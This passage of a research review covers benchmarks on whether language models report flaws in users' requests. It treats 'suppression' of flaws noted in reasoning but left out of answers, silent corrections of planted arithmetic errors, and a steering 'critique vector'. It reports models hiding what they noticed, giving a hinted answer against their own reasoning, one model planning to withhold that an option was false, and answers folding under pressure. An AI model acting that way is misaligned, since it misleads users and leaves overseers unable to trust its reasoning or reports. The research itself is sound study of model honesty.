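| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39.6% | 1.6% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.3% | 1.3% | 68.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.3% | 2.0% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 25.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |

By this measure, Qwen's large lead almost disappears. If 10% of users' inputs were flawed, about 26% of the largest Qwen model's objections would be justified, compared with 74% of Claude's. Larger Qwen models caught more flaws and raised fewer false alarms, so size seems to help within that family. This check did not include the families with the lowest main scores, such as Gemma, so the widest gaps between families may still be real.

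### Objections that stay in the reasoning

For five models with visible reasoning, Li and colleagues scored the reasoning and the answer separately. In their reasoning, the models noted between 42% and 51% of the flaws, but they reported only 15% to 40% in their answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 left out 28% of the flaws it had noted, and ByteDance's Doubao left out 68%. The models therefore differed much more in how many flaws they reported than in how many they noticed. This is better evidence that training matters than the comparison of model families, although it doesn't identify which part of training is responsible.

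*RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) studies the same problem in 4,623 requests for recommendations of films, news, local businesses, sports goods and books. Each request has a flaw, and the model also sees some of the user's history and the items on offer. For example, a user asks for a book with type larger than 12 points, but the catalogue doesn't list type sizes. A model may recommend a book anyway and invent the type size.

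Nine of the 11 models objected in 54–60% of cases. The other two, from the older Llama 3.1 family, objected in 19% and 23%. Size made little difference among the open Qwen3.5 models, which objected in 56.5% of cases at 35 billion parameters, 59.8% at 122 billion and 59.0% at 397 billion. On 400 requests without a flaw, the 11 models objected 0.55% of the time.

Chen and colleagues then examined 31,172 responses from seven models whose reasoning they could read. They define the suppression rate as

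suppression rate = flaws noted in the reasoning but not in the answer / flaws noted in the reasoning.

In 6,625 responses, the model noted the flaw while reasoning but left it out of its answer, a suppression rate of 26.9%. These figures imply that the model had noted the flaw in about half of all the answers that raised no objection. The suppression rate ranged from 19.9% for GPT-5.5 to 30.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

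It varied far more by type of flaw. The middle column here is calculated from the paper's counts.

| Type of flaw | Noted in the reasoning | Suppression rate |
|---|---|---|
| The request leaves out something needed to choose | 41% | 73.2% |
| The request contradicts itself or the information shown | 93% | 22.7% |
| The request is for something the system may not or cannot do | 88% | 19.2% |
| The request depends on information that isn't available | 98% | 12.5% |

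Suppression isn't always a failure. One user asks which of two weight benches is better for heavy lifting and can support "my weight and the plates I'm using", but gives no weights. One bench has a listed limit of 600 pounds and the other has no listed limit. A model could reasonably notice the missing information, recommend the 600-pound bench and say nothing more. Excluding this type of flaw lowers the suppression rate to about 19%. A model may also raise doubts about a good request in its reasoning, and it is then right to leave those doubts out of its answer. The 0.55% false-alarm rate applies only to answers, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

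*Don't Take the Premise for Granted* suggests that companies train models to complete requests more than to question them. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes models that received a misleading hint about a multiple-choice question, worked out the right answer in their reasoning, and then gave the hinted one. In one response, gpt-oss-120B planned in its reasoning not to tell the user that an option was false, to avoid confusion. Models can also contradict their reasoning under simple pressure. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026), when Qwen3-32B was asked "Are you sure?" about an anatomy question, it again concluded in its reasoning that the answer was C, then answered D.

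### What happens as reasoning gets longer

Chen and colleagues also divided each model's responses into ten equal groups by length of reasoning. A critique counts as fully successful if the answer reports the flaw and gets full marks for identifying its cause and for handling it well.

| Length of reasoning | Flaw noted in the reasoning | Flaw reported in the answer | Fully successful critique in the answer |
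|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest tenth | 69.5% | 56.0% | 46.6% |
| Second tenth | 77.1% | 59.6% | 48.6% |
| Seventh tenth | 84.1% | 62.9% | 39.1% |
| Ninth tenth | 80.1% | 56.1% | 30.3% |
| Longest tenth | 70.2% | 38.9% | 18.2% |

When grouped into tenths by reasoning length, detection peaked in the seventh tenth, while successful critiques were most common in the second and then declined. Chen and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning improves detection but not the quality of the critique. The raw figures only partly support this, because detection also fell sharply in the longest tenth. Detection keeps rising or levels off only in curves adjusted for the model, the type of flaw, the source of the request and the amount of text shown. In those curves, detection in the answer rose from 55% for fairly short reasoning to 60% for very long reasoning, while successful critiques fell from 50%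 to 23%.

Harder requests probably lead to both longer reasoning and poorer critiques, and the adjustment cannot fully remove that effect, so these results do not show that thinking longer makes critiques worse. The test also limited each response to 6,000 tokens. In the longest tenth, the reasoning alone had a median length of 4,855 tokens, so some models may have run out of space before they could state an objection. Such a response would count as suppression even though the token limit caused the omission.

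Li and colleagues ran the only experiment that varied reasoning effort directly, testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 120 of the flawed inputs from *MMPCBench*. When effort went from low to high, flaw detection in the model's answers rose from 39.3% to 46.7%, and the share of noticed flaws that it left out of them fell from 27% to 19%.

### Right answers after wrong reasoning

Conversely, a model can reach the right answer even though its reasoning contains an error it never mentions. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues produced such cases in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (March 2026) by planting arithmetic errors at the start of models' reasoning and letting the models continue.

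In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four, and sells the rest for $2 each. The planted error was 3 + 4 = 6. In its reasoning, the model continued from this error, calculated that ten eggs were left, and concluded that Janet makes $20. But in its answer, it added 3 and 4 correctly and gave $18, without mentioning the mistake.

Three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, silently corrected the error on 55–77% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K and openly corrected it on less than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected it openly on 42.7% and silently on 20.1%. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) had already compared recoveries in which a model acknowledges its error with ones in which it doesn't, although Phan and colleagues believed that nobody had documented silent recoveries before. The 2024 study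 found that changes that made one kind more common made the other less common.

Phan and colleagues interpret the silent recoveries as a hidden ability to detect errors. A simpler explanation is that the model solves the problem again when it writes its answer. It would then get $18 whether or not it had noticed anything wrong. Similarly, a judge can reject a wrong answer by re-solving the problem without finding the faulty step.

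Several of their tests address alternative explanations:

- To rule out memorised answers, they rewrote the problems with new numbers and settings. The three R1 models still recovered silently in 69–72% of cases, so memory of the original answers cannot explain the result.
- To test whether the models were ignoring the reasoning, they hid the question. Silent recovery continued at 41–67%. But the reasoning in the printed example repeats all the numbers, so the model could still redo the sum.
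- They also made the answer begin with "Based on my thinking above". The rate fell to 32–63%, but this wording doesn't stop a model from recalculating either.

When a model made its own reasoning mistake on GSM8K, with no error planted, its answer was right only about 5–11% of the time. A model can easily fix a planted slip by redoing 3 + 4, but if it has misunderstood a problem, it will probably misunderstand it again. This also suggests that the models lack a general ability to detect errors silently, since such an ability should have caught more of these mistakes.

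### A direction linked to error detection

Phan and colleagues also looked for signs of error detection inside the models. While a model writes, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. The team averaged these over each final answer and compared normal runs with runs in which the model had recovered from a planted error. The average difference is what they call the critique vector:

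*v* = average of (activations after a recovery − activations in a normal run).

A simple classifier could tell the two kinds of run apart almost perfectly. This alone doesn't show that the model had detected an error, because the classifier might be responding only to the presence of an error in the preceding reasoning. When Phan and colleagues applied it to runs in which the model had not recovered, it labelled 64–68% of them as recoveries. They consider this close to the 50% expected from guessing, but a classifier that responded only to recovery should have labelled almost none of them as recoveries.

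A second classifier, trained only on runs with planted errors, separated recoveries from failures well. Given one run of each kind from GSM8K, it ranked the recovery higher in 89–99% of cases. So the activations contain information about recovery beyond the presence of an error. But by the end of an answer, the model has already written either the right numbers or the wrong ones, and the classifier may be detecting that difference.

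The strongest evidence comes from changing a model's activations while it works. The team added or subtracted the critique vector while models looked for errors in solutions that other models had written. The solutions came from *ProcessBench* and from the puzzle solutions that Tyen and colleagues had marked.

| Test | Change in accuracy, vector added | Change in accuracy, vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|
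| *ProcessBench* | +1.8 to +2.5 points | −1.5 to −4.2 points |
| Marked puzzle solutions | +1.3 to +7.3 points | −1.7 to −5.1 points |

All four models improved when the team added the vector and got worse when they subtracted it. Using the model's representation of the word "wrong" instead had no consistent effect. This is good evidence that the vector influences error detection, including on problems unlike those used to find it, but most of the effects are small.

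It is less clear what the vector represents. The words it makes most likely include "Wait", "however", "wrongly" and "Nope", and adding it also made Qwen3-4B reject some correct solutions. It may therefore make a model readier to doubt and recheck its work, rather than carry information about a particular error. Adding just the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the R1 models' silent recoveries on GSM8K from 55–77% to 22–31%. Phan and colleagues attribute this drop to models correcting the error openly instead.
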